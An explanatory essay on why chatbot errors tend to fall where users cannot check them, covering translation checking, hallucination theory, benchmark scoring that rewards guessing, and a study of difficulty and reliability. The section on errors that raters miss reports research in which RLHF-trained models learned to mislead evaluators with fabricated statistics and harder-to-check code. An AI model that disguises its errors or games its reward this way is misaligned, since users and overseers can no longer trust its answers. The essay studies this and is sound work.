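# Why language model errors concentrate where users cannot check them

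## What the claim says and how its three parts combine

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people can question in ordinary words. Chatbots answer most questions fluently but get some wrong, usually in the same tone. One worry is that these errors are concentrated where users are least able to notice them, because people often ask about subjects they do not know, and models may also fail more often on those subjects.

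Suppose a woman who reads only English wants to pass on a letter about a vaccination clinic to a neighbour who reads only Spanish. She pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a Spanish translation. Almost any page of Spanish would look right to her, so if the translation gives the wrong day for the clinic, she will probably send it anyway. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) studied 73 English speakers with little Spanish in roughly this position. Participants saw official COVID-19 guidance, one sentence at a time, beside a Spanish machine translation, and judged whether the translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reader first. On the whole, they recognised good translations more reliably than they spotted bad ones.

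Her case illustrates five terms. *User scrutiny* is a person's own checking of a model's answer before relying on it, which here means whatever she does to check the letter before sending it. An *undetected error* is a wrong answer that she takes to be right. Her *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that she recognises as wrong, which must be close to zero for Spanish. The *cost of checking* is the time and knowledge needed to establish whether an answer is right. She would have to find a bilingual reader and perhaps pay them, while a bilingual friend could check the letter in a minute. If the chatbot had declined the job, or replied that it did not know how to translate some phrase, that would count as *avoidance*.

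Sending the faulty letter would be *overreliance*, which means following a model's answer when it is wrong. Overreliance and undetected error usually occur together, but she might suspect the translation and send it anyway because the clinic is tomorrow and she has nobody to ask. Researchers also count overreliance in different ways, so their figures are not always comparable. Ki and colleagues describe it as accepting incorrect advice, but count only cases in which a participant changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one after seeing feedback on the translation.

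*Human difficulty*, finally, is how likely people are to fail a question. Researchers measure it by people's actual success rate or by asking people to estimate it, and the estimates can be wrong. Difficulty also depends on the person. The sender cannot translate the letter into Spanish, though millions of other people could do it easily. The worry is about what is hard for the particular user, but researchers often have only an average over many people.

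### Three claims that can fail separately

The worry combines three claims. The first, *selective consultation*, is that people ask a model more often about questions they cannot answer themselves. The second concerns *difficulty concordance*, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the questions that people find hard. The third is that the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a person notices, falls as questions get harder for people.

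None of the three parts implies the others. An office worker who has a chatbot draft her routine emails is using it for something she could do herself. A model might translate well into a language that most of its users cannot read but get a sum wrong that a child could do, in which case human difficulty would be a poor guide to its errors. Some hard questions have answers that anyone can check. The Spanish letter arguably has only two of the three features. The sender asks for help because she cannot write Spanish, and she cannot check the translation, but models learn from a lot of Spanish text and may well make few mistakes in a short letter. All three features would probably be present if the letter were in a language with little written text.

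The claim that errors concentrate where users cannot check them is stronger than the claim that people are bad at spotting a model's errors. Someone who catches a quarter of the wrong answers in every subject is evidence for the weaker claim but not the stronger one. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. If detection is low everywhere, a general reminder to be careful might raise it everywhere. But if detection is low mainly on hard questions, the reminder may help mostly on easy ones, where users were already catching many of the errors.

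### The share of errors that nobody catches

Sort the questions that come up in someone's life or work by how hard they are for that person. At each level of difficulty, let q be the share of all questions that belong there, c the chance that the person consults the model on such a question, e the model's error rate on it and s the person's detection rate. Then

undetected share of errors = Σ q·c·e·(1 − s) / Σ q·c·e

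where both sums run over the levels. The product q·c·e is the share of all questions that the person asks and the model gets wrong. Multiplying it by (1 − s) keeps only the errors that the person misses. The whole fraction is therefore an average of the person's miss rate, with more weight on the levels where more errors land.

Arithmetically, the claim requires the detection rate s to fall as questions get harder. If s is the same at every level, it comes out of the sum, and the undetected share is 1 − s, whatever people ask and wherever the model fails. If s does fall, either selective consultation or difficulty concordance alone raises the undetected share, because each puts more weight on the hard questions. But these two affect the share only through their product, so a model that did unusually well on what people find hard could cancel the effect of selective consultation.

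The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 questions that come up, 80 are easy for the user and 20 are hard, judged by how often she would answer them correctly herself. She asks the model 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, or 8 easy and 14 hard. The model gets 4% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones wrong, so she can expect 0.32 wrong answers on easy questions and 2.8 on hard ones, 3.12 in all. She catches 70% of the errors on easy questions and 20% of those on hard ones, so she catches 0.784 of the 3.12 expected errors, or about 25%, and misses the other 75%.

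If she had asked the model all 100 questions, she would have received 7.2 wrong answers and caught 3.04 of them, or 42%. So a researcher who gave her the full set in a laboratory would report a detection rate of 42%, even though she catches 25% in ordinary use.

The 75% depends both on which questions she asks and on where the model fails. If the model's overall error rate stayed at 7.2% but its errors were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, 62% of the errors on the questions she asks would go undetected instead of 75%. If she also consulted the model on all 100 questions, the figure would fall to 40%, because her detection rate averages 60% across them. The table compares these cases with two others.

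| Model's error rate, easy / hard questions | Undetected share if she asks all 100 questions | Undetected share on the questions she does ask | Undetected errors per 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 20% | 58% | 75% | 10.6 |
| 7.2% / 7.2% | 40% | 62% | 4.5 |
| 8% / 4% | 36% | 53% | 2.9 |
| 1% / 10% | 66% | 77% | 5.2 |

*Invented figures. The last two columns assume that she consults the model on 10% of easy and 70% of hard questions.*

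Moving from evenly spread errors to concentrated ones raises the undetected share by only 13 points, but it more than doubles the number of undetected errors per consultation, as the last column shows. Concordance makes errors harder to catch on average, and she also gets more of them because she asks mostly hard questions. The row with 8% and 4% has the same overall error rate of 7.2%, but there the model makes fewer errors on hard questions, so asking mostly hard questions reduces the number she gets.

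The bottom row shows a better model, which errs on 1% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. Undetected errors fall from 10.6% to 5.2% of consultations. Their share of all errors still rises slightly, from 75% to 77%, because the improvement removed proportionally more of the errors that the user could have caught. The undetected share can therefore rise even when a model does less harm, so anyone who quotes one of these figures ought to give the other.

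The formula simplifies in two ways. It ignores right answers that the user rejects, a problem that Ki and colleagues call under-reliance and that has its own drawbacks. It also treats all questions at one difficulty level alike. If the user asks the hard questions she understands least, her detection rate on those questions will be lower than her rate on hard questions in general, and s should be the lower rate.

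### When checking is easier than answering

The claim about detection has exceptions among questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Few people can rearrange the letters of "carthorse" into another English word, but anyone who sees "orchestra" can confirm it letter by letter. Similarly, a program may take a day to write and a minute to check with a good set of tests, although the tests catch only what their writer thought of testing. On such questions, a person may fail nearly every time and still catch nearly every wrong answer, so s stays high even where human difficulty, measured by success rate, is greatest.

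The effort of checking an answer therefore matters most to the user, and it can differ from the difficulty of producing the answer. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) discusses this for university mathematics, where some checks are quick and limited but others take nearly as much competence as doing the work. For instance, a result may be correct only if someone chose sensible assumptions when modeling a real situation. Osano proposes that students delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify. This rule would forbid the woman with the letter to use machine translation at all, which seems too strict outside a classroom.

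In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a piece of work and the cost of verifying it. They expect computing to keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. They also observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered where people could check the output in seconds, citing chat, images and short bursts of code. Chat fits this description only in part, because a reader can see in seconds whether a reply is on topic and well put, but can tell that quickly whether it is true only if they already know the subject.

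Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), all participants thought they could solve the simple problems themselves, but only 86.4% felt able to verify a solution. For the complex problems, the figures were 63.6% and 59.1%. These self-ratings from about two dozen people are weak evidence, but they suggest that the anagram is a special case and that the ability to check may decline along with the ability to answer. Some people also resent the effort of checking. One respondent to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

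How hard a translation is to check also depends on who is checking it. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) analyses 333 translation errors that evaluators had reported, of which 325, about 98%, could be identified from the translated text alone. The neighbour who reads the letter could therefore catch many errors that the sender cannot. She might notice a garbled sentence and ask about it. She would presumably also miss a wrong date in faultless Spanish, and the count excludes errors that no evaluator reported.

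### Finding out later, or never

A statement that a layperson cannot check now may become checkable later. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes this point in *Experts* (2001), an article on how laypeople can assess experts. He calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot establish its truth and exoteric if a novice can, and he insists that the same statement can change from one to the other. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to check it on that date. He also gives the example of a driver who has no idea what will fix the car but can watch the mechanic make the repair and see whether the car runs.

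A user may likewise miss a chatbot's error at first and discover it later, when the recipe fails or the train turns out not to run on Sundays. For small matters, discovering an error later is often good enough. It doesn't help when the harm happens at the same time as the discovery, and the woman with the letter may never hear what became of it.

Economists call purchases of that sort *credence goods*. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to Phillip Nelson's classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives examples of Nelson's other categories. Ordinary goods such as petrol have well-known characteristics, search goods such as clothes can be inspected before paying, and experience goods such as wine reveal their quality once bought or drunk. With a credence good,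 such as medical treatment or car repair, the buyer often cannot judge the quality even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that customers still worry after paying for a repair, because the work may have been unnecessary or never done.

Goldman's example of a repaired car is consistent with the economists' because the two concern different questions. The driver can see that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Chatbot answers raise the same two kinds of question. Someone who takes a remedy that a chatbot suggested can tell whether she feels better, but she learns little from that about whether the answer was correct.

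The rest of the economic theory applies less well to language models. It is mostly about sellers who exploit their customers' ignorance, and about rules on liability or verification that stop them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the standard model to markets with generative AI. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, lets the consumer pay to verify an expert's recommendation, and finds that cheaper verification does not always leave the consumer better off. Consumer surplus is zero both when verification is prohibitively expensive and when it is free. This result depends on an expert who sets prices with the customer's checking in mind. A chatbot that mistranslates a date has no such strategy, and an easier check seems simply better for its user. The theory's observation that experience need not teach a buyer which purchases were bad still applies.

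### Judging the source instead of the answer

When people cannot check an answer, they can still ask whether its source deserves belief. Goldman traces the problem of judging a source to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's own version, the "novice/2-expert problem", a layperson must decide which of two putative experts to trust more when they contradict each other in a field where the layperson has no opinions worth using. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

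*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, distinguishes settling an issue oneself from assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. It describes the first approach as extremely unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a significant edge. Users who scrutinize a model's answer to a hard question are very often attempting this first approach.

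Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A chatbot user starts out worse off than Goldman's novice, who knows somebody is wrong because two experts disagree. The user gets a single fluent answer, without that warning. Arguments are of limited use to someone who cannot assess their premises. Goldman says a novice may still learn something from how experts debate, e.g. if one side rebuts every point and the other never manages to. But he warns that quickness and smoothness can be mere polish, and chatbots show both on every subject.

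Agreement is what many people look for in practice. A respondent to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* described running a Google search for reputable sources that echo the AI's answer. Goldman gives the condition under which this helps. Suppose that source X asserts a claim H. Learning that source Y asserts it too should raise one's confidence further only if

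P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y repeats X regardless of the truth, the two probabilities are equal and Y's agreement adds nothing, however reliable X is. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. Similarly, a web page could repeat a chatbot's error because its author used the chatbot, or because both drew on the same mistaken article. A second chatbot has a similar problem if it learned from much the same text. To know whether a page's agreement adds anything, the user has to know where the page came from, which is sometimes as hard to establish as the answer.

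Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they are possible because some statements become exoteric. A novice who repeatedly sees a forecaster's predictions come true can infer that the forecaster has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. But the track record a chatbot user builds from her own checking is biased, and the invented figures above show how large the bias might be. In 100 consultations she receives about 14 wrong answers and notices between 3 and 4. If she takes the errors she notices for all the errors there are, she will think the model errs about a quarter as often as it does. Even checking every easy answer perfectly would not correct this, because she would find an error rate of 4%, which is accurate for easy questions but only a fifth of the rate on hard ones. Outcomes she learns of later would correct her estimate, where there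 are any.

### Relying on an answer one cannot check

Consulting the model can still be worthwhile even when some of its errors go undetected. Suppose that the user would get 30% of the hard questions right on her own (another invented figure). She would then correctly answer about 4 of the 14 hard questions that she takes to the model. If she instead accepts all of the model's answers without checking them, she gets about 11 right. Nearly 3 are wrong, and she would have missed most of those errors even if she had tried to check, but she still does far better than she would have on her own.

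People in this position may know they are taking a chance. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 452 visitors to a language museum help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item, using English translations of her messages. The visitors could read the translations but many could barely read the originals, the reverse of the situation with the letter. Those who knew no Spanish failed to notice the errors. The researchers found that visitors without good Spanish often relied on faulty translations because they could not assess them and had no other information, rather than because they believed the translations were correct.

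Whether it is sensible to rely on an unchecked answer depends on the stakes and the alternatives. If acting on a right answer gains g and acting on a wrong one loses l, both compared with doing nothing, then acting on an answer with error rate e is better on average than doing nothing when (1 − e)·g > e·l. With an error rate of 20%, this holds if the loss is less than four times the gain. A letter about a clinic plausibly meets this condition, because without it the neighbour would miss the appointment anyway. A translated dosage for a child's medicine may well not, and there the comparison should include asking a pharmacist as well as doing nothing.

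The calculation requires only the error rate for questions of the same kind, not a judgment of the particular answer. Several respondents to the 2026 survey on checking asked for something close to this when they said they wanted to know how often AI is wrong. But a single overall figure could mislead them badly. In the worked example, the model errs on 7.2% of all questions, and a user who put that number into the inequality would accept a loss of up to nearly thirteen times the gain. The right limit is four times the gain on the hard questions, which make up most of what she asks.

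## Why training leaves errors on rare and hard-to-judge questions

Developers train a chatbot in two stages, and both can leave errors that users will struggle to find. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, but it learns little about facts that seldom appear there. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people approve of, but human approval corrects an error only if the person judging the answer notices it.

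### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai could see at once that all three were wrong, but most other people would have had to look up his birthday.

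The four researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, call a plausible falsehood of this kind a *hallucination*. They prove that a base model must produce some, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in its training text. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, four give a famous footballer's, and the other two each give a different private citizen's. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that none of the other nine mentions the same person. So an eleventh statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

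If a base model is asked for birthdays, and people come up in the questions as often as they do in the source, about a fifth of the questions will be about people who weren't in its training text. A base model imitates its source, which states dates, so it will give dates for these people too. No pattern connects names with birthdays, so these answers will be right about once in 365 tries. The model's overall error rate is then just under 20%, even if it has memorised all of that text and the text contained no mistakes.

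The theorem turns this into a lower bound. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, r is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If r is 20% and N is 100 million, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the bound is 18% when δ is zero. With the same r but only 10,000 statements, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, so the bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate.

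The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could predict the text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but if the training text mostly gave answers, its δ is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The proof therefore covers base models that imitate their training text well. It does not show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate, because post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

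The theorem follows from a more general result about judging and producing answers. Kalai and colleagues use a model's own probabilities to sort a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it sorts, apart from small corrections. For unseen birthdays, half the sorting verdicts are wrong, so the error rate when writing must be close to 100%. Errors therefore have to occur where the training text gives no way to tell true from false. A user may have another way, such as knowing the person.

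Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not include questions or the option of not answering. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, their basic bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases and made the model less well calibrated, as the theory would suggest.

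### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

If a chatbot could simply decline to answer, the obvious remedy would be to train it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right then expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

from guessing and 0 from declining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With p at 30%, a guess earns 0.3 points on average under the usual scoring. With a penalty of 3 it loses 1.8, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

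Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The version of their work published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not.

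| Model | Right / wrong, no safeguard | Right / wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

*Shares of all questions, calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a one-point penalty for errors. The models ran with default settings, so the rows are not a fair ranking.*

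The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds and lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. There is a proof that guessing has an advantage under such scoring, and the experiment measured the loss of accuracy. The claim that such scoring explains why hallucination has persisted is an inference from the incentives, since the experiment rescored existing models and did not train any under a different scoring rule.

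Some models decline to answer when they should. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about microbes with invented names and told them they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. The best, gpt-5-nano, made something up for 0.5% of the names, and the worst, a small Llama model, for 92%. An invented species may be an easy case, though. To decline a question about Kalai's birthday, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned about a real person from those it hasn't. Tuned models also do not always decline more often than their predecessors.

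### Rare in text and unknown to the asker

The theorem is about text, not what people know. Linking it to human difficulty requires the further assumption that few people know the facts that are rare in text, which is plausible but unproved. Outside their own lives, people learn most facts from what others have written or said, so they have few chances to learn a fact that few people have recorded. A birthday that appears in one obituary is obscure to a model and to nearly every user for much the same reason, and someone who asks about it probably doesn't already know it.

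But some specialist facts appear in many texts, so models can get them right even when most users don't know them. Many people could not name the capital of Burkina Faso, yet models rarely get a capital wrong, as Kalai and colleagues observe, because every capital appears repeatedly in training text. The same should be true of much of standard medicine or the manual of a popular programming language. Most users find these subjects hard, but rarity gives no reason to expect many errors there.

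A fact can also be rare in text even though many people know it. Hundreds of people may know which way the door of a village shop opens, but perhaps none of them has written it down. Small details in films are similar, and models do get questions about them wrong. People who know these facts could easily catch the errors, but they have little reason to ask. A visitor planning a trip with a wheelchair does have a reason to ask about the door, but has no easy way to check the answer.

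Errors also have causes other than rarity. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and others cite them, so few references should occur only once. Yet models have invented references often enough that the problem is well known. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Invented references are also easy to check, since searching for the title usually shows whether the work exists.

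*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on some of the most common words in the language after giving them special meanings, as a contract does when it defines "Trademarks" as the names in an appendix. The models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. For GPT-6-astra, a much stronger model, the error rates were 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%. A familiar word gives no sign that its definition is missing. On about 41% of the questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash first got wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts, so comparing two answers would not have revealed those errors. A user who had skipped the contract's definitions would presumably misread the clause in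 the same way and not notice the error.

Fairly recent models are still less accurate about rare entities than about well-known ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write longer texts about both kinds of entity and scored how factual the texts were. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the obscure ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on the well-known entities as on the obscure ones. Even GPT-5's gap matters to readers, because they are least likely to be able to correct the texts about obscure entities from memory.

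Web search should help, since one good page can answer a question about a fact that appeared once in training. Search results and linked pages from Wikipedia made the Qwen and Llama models more accurate on obscure entities in English. But those were smaller models drawing on a tidy encyclopedia, so the result gives little idea of how much live web search reduces a current chatbot's errors. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also finds that retrievers, the programs that select passages for a model to read, do worse on rare entities too. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

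In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the passages a retriever selected included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 70% to 97% on the synthetic questions, but fixed only about half of the errors on real contracts. A user who sees an answer cite a passage from her own contract may feel that the answer has been checked, even if the passage that would have changed it is elsewhere in the document.

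### Errors that raters miss

Post-training often uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. The judges are usually short of time and may not know the subject.

Suppose raters approve every right answer and catch a share s of the wrong ones. If approval gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, a wrong answer gets 1 − s on average, so correcting it raises the average reward by s. If raters caught 70% of errors on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, like the user in the invented example above, a correction would add 0.7 on an easy question and only 0.2 on a hard one. Disguising the error so well that no rater could spot it would add just as much as correcting it. If the model never learned a fact,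 it can't correct an error about it. It can only disguise the error or avoid the question, and raters may not like avoidance.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and they earned more money for correct judgments. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the coding task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

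| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Results from Wen and colleagues. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.*

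Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people did not approve fell from 53–59% to 30–35%. People must have recognized even fewer answers as wrong, because answering "unsure" also counted as not approving. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training.

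After training, errors in the outputs were harder to spot. The reading model's earlier arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. Its later arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became less readable, so the students relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one case, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the one written before training passed 58.3%, but the students' tests found errors only in the earlier program.

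The study's evidence about raters has limits. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train on for the programming task, so they instead rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, after a pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. This substitute agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but only the reading results are evidence about training on human judgments themselves. The models were also small by today's standards, and three minutes is not long for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words.

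Time pressure on the original raters can't be the whole explanation. The judgments behind the first reward for the reading task came from people with no time limit, and the trained model still misled readers who had three minutes. The second reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own questions and choose between two models' answers. Its raters are users, with the same reasons as other users to ask about what they do not know. If they mainly ask such questions, their votes will be least informative where a correction is most needed. This is an inference, because Wen and colleagues did not measure what the voters knew.

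### Rewards that a program can check

Laboratories increasingly use rewards that don't depend on human judgment. A program can run code against a set of tests, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, so a wrong answer can't earn a reward by persuading a human rater.

Wen and colleagues tested this idea in a small trial. They trained the same kinds of model with a reward based on true success, measured by the correct option for the reading task and the benchmark's full set of tests for the programs. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Because the reward ignored the explanations on the reading task, they became generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem, although the trial covered only 160 of the original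 250 questions.

Their main programming experiment also used an automatic reward, but training on it made wrong programs harder to catch because the tests covered less. Many wrong programs can pass two simple tests, and training produced some that also passed the students' own simple tests. An automatic reward can therefore miss the same errors as a hurried rater if it checks only what a hurried rater would check.

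Even when developers check answers thoroughly during training, the improvement should be largest on questions that users can easily check themselves. A developer can reward correct code because tests exist, and a programmer who uses the model can often run tests too. Letter counting, which any user can check, is a small example. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason in steps, spells the word out and counts correctly. No program can score whether a summary of a dispute is fair or whether advice to leave a job was good, so these answers depend on somebody's judgment during training and on the user's judgment afterwards.

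The match isn't exact, because a developer may have answers that the user lacks. A student with a new mathematics problem can't check the model's answer against a known solution, but may benefit from the model's training on thousands of problems that had one. Careful reasoning learned on such problems might also carry over to questions that nobody can score, which would weaken the argument considerably. Facts that appear once are harder, because a developer could reward the model for getting some of them right, but it would learn little about the rest. For those, the model needs to learn when to decline, which it can't do from a reward that gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

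## One study that measured model errors, human difficulty and human checking together

Training gives reasons to expect errors on rare facts and on answers that raters judge badly, but researchers have to measure whether people also find those questions hard and miss those errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured both on the same five kinds of question. They scored about 4.2 million model answers, asked people how hard the questions were, and had people judge whether answers were right. The study tests two parts of the claim, difficulty concordance and the fall in the detection rate. It can't test selective consultation, because the researchers chose the questions.

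### Models, questions and a scale of difficulty

The 32 models are ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The earliest date from 2020 and the latest, including GPT-4, from 2023. Seventeen are base models. The other fifteen are tuned models, which their developers trained further to follow instructions, some with human feedback. Nine of the tuned models share their pretraining with a base model in the study, so any difference within those pairs should come from the tuning.

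| Task set | Questions | What makes a question harder | Example | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | "ngiotuq" (quoting) | 50 |
| City geography | 2,341 | A less well-known city | The largest city less than 98 km from Altea | 93 |
| Science | 1,544 | People's own ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do | 37 |
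| Text transformation | 730 | Longer texts and more changes | Listing a patient's drugs alphabetically | 65 |

*Task sets used by Zhou and colleagues. A score of 35 means that people put the average person's chance of failing at 35%.*

The science questions are multiple-choice, 1,000 of them basic and 544 at graduate level. The researchers gave each model every question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and websites.

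The difficulty scores come from the first of two human studies, which compared how hard people thought the questions were with how well they did on them and how confident they felt. For each task set, the researchers looked for a measurable feature that tracked people's expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are therefore estimates of difficulty, not measured success rates. The sum in the table involves a single carry, so a score of 35 seems to overstate how hard it would be for someone with a pencil.

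The scores also depend on who gave them. The participants came from the recruitment website Prolific, and most were not experts in the subjects. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote this study, argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that comparisons with "human level" often mislead when the people tested come from a narrow population. They propose calibrating questions to the world population instead.

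### Errors on easy questions

All the models were right less often on questions that people expected to be harder. The correlation between expected difficulty and accuracy was high in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. To that extent, the study supports the second part of the claim, and a user's sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where a model is more likely to fail.

But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest ones right, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 was an exception on the easier science questions, where it was almost perfect. Overall, it improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions.

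"Easy" sometimes means only easier than the other questions in the set. The paper's three example geography questions, including one about the surroundings of Toronto, all score above 90 for difficulty, so a model that fails on an easier one may be failing on something most people don't know. The anagrams are better evidence that models fail on questions people find easy, since some have only three letters and the GPT models made errors on easy anagrams too.

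The researchers call this pattern "difficulty discordance", a name that can mislead. Their measure of concordance is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. A model whose success rate falls steadily from 80% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest would score poorly because it has no such boundary, yet 65% of its errors would be on the harder half of the questions. Tuned models scored lower than base models on this measure, but most of their errors could still have been on harder questions.

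Errors on easy questions weaken the claim that errors concentrate where users cannot check them. If a new model fixes errors mainly on hard questions, the remaining errors are spread more evenly. In the invented example above, halving the model's error rate on hard questions alone lowers the share of errors the user misses from 75% to 71%. It also leaves her much better off, because undetected errors fall from 10.6 to 5.5 per 100 consultations.

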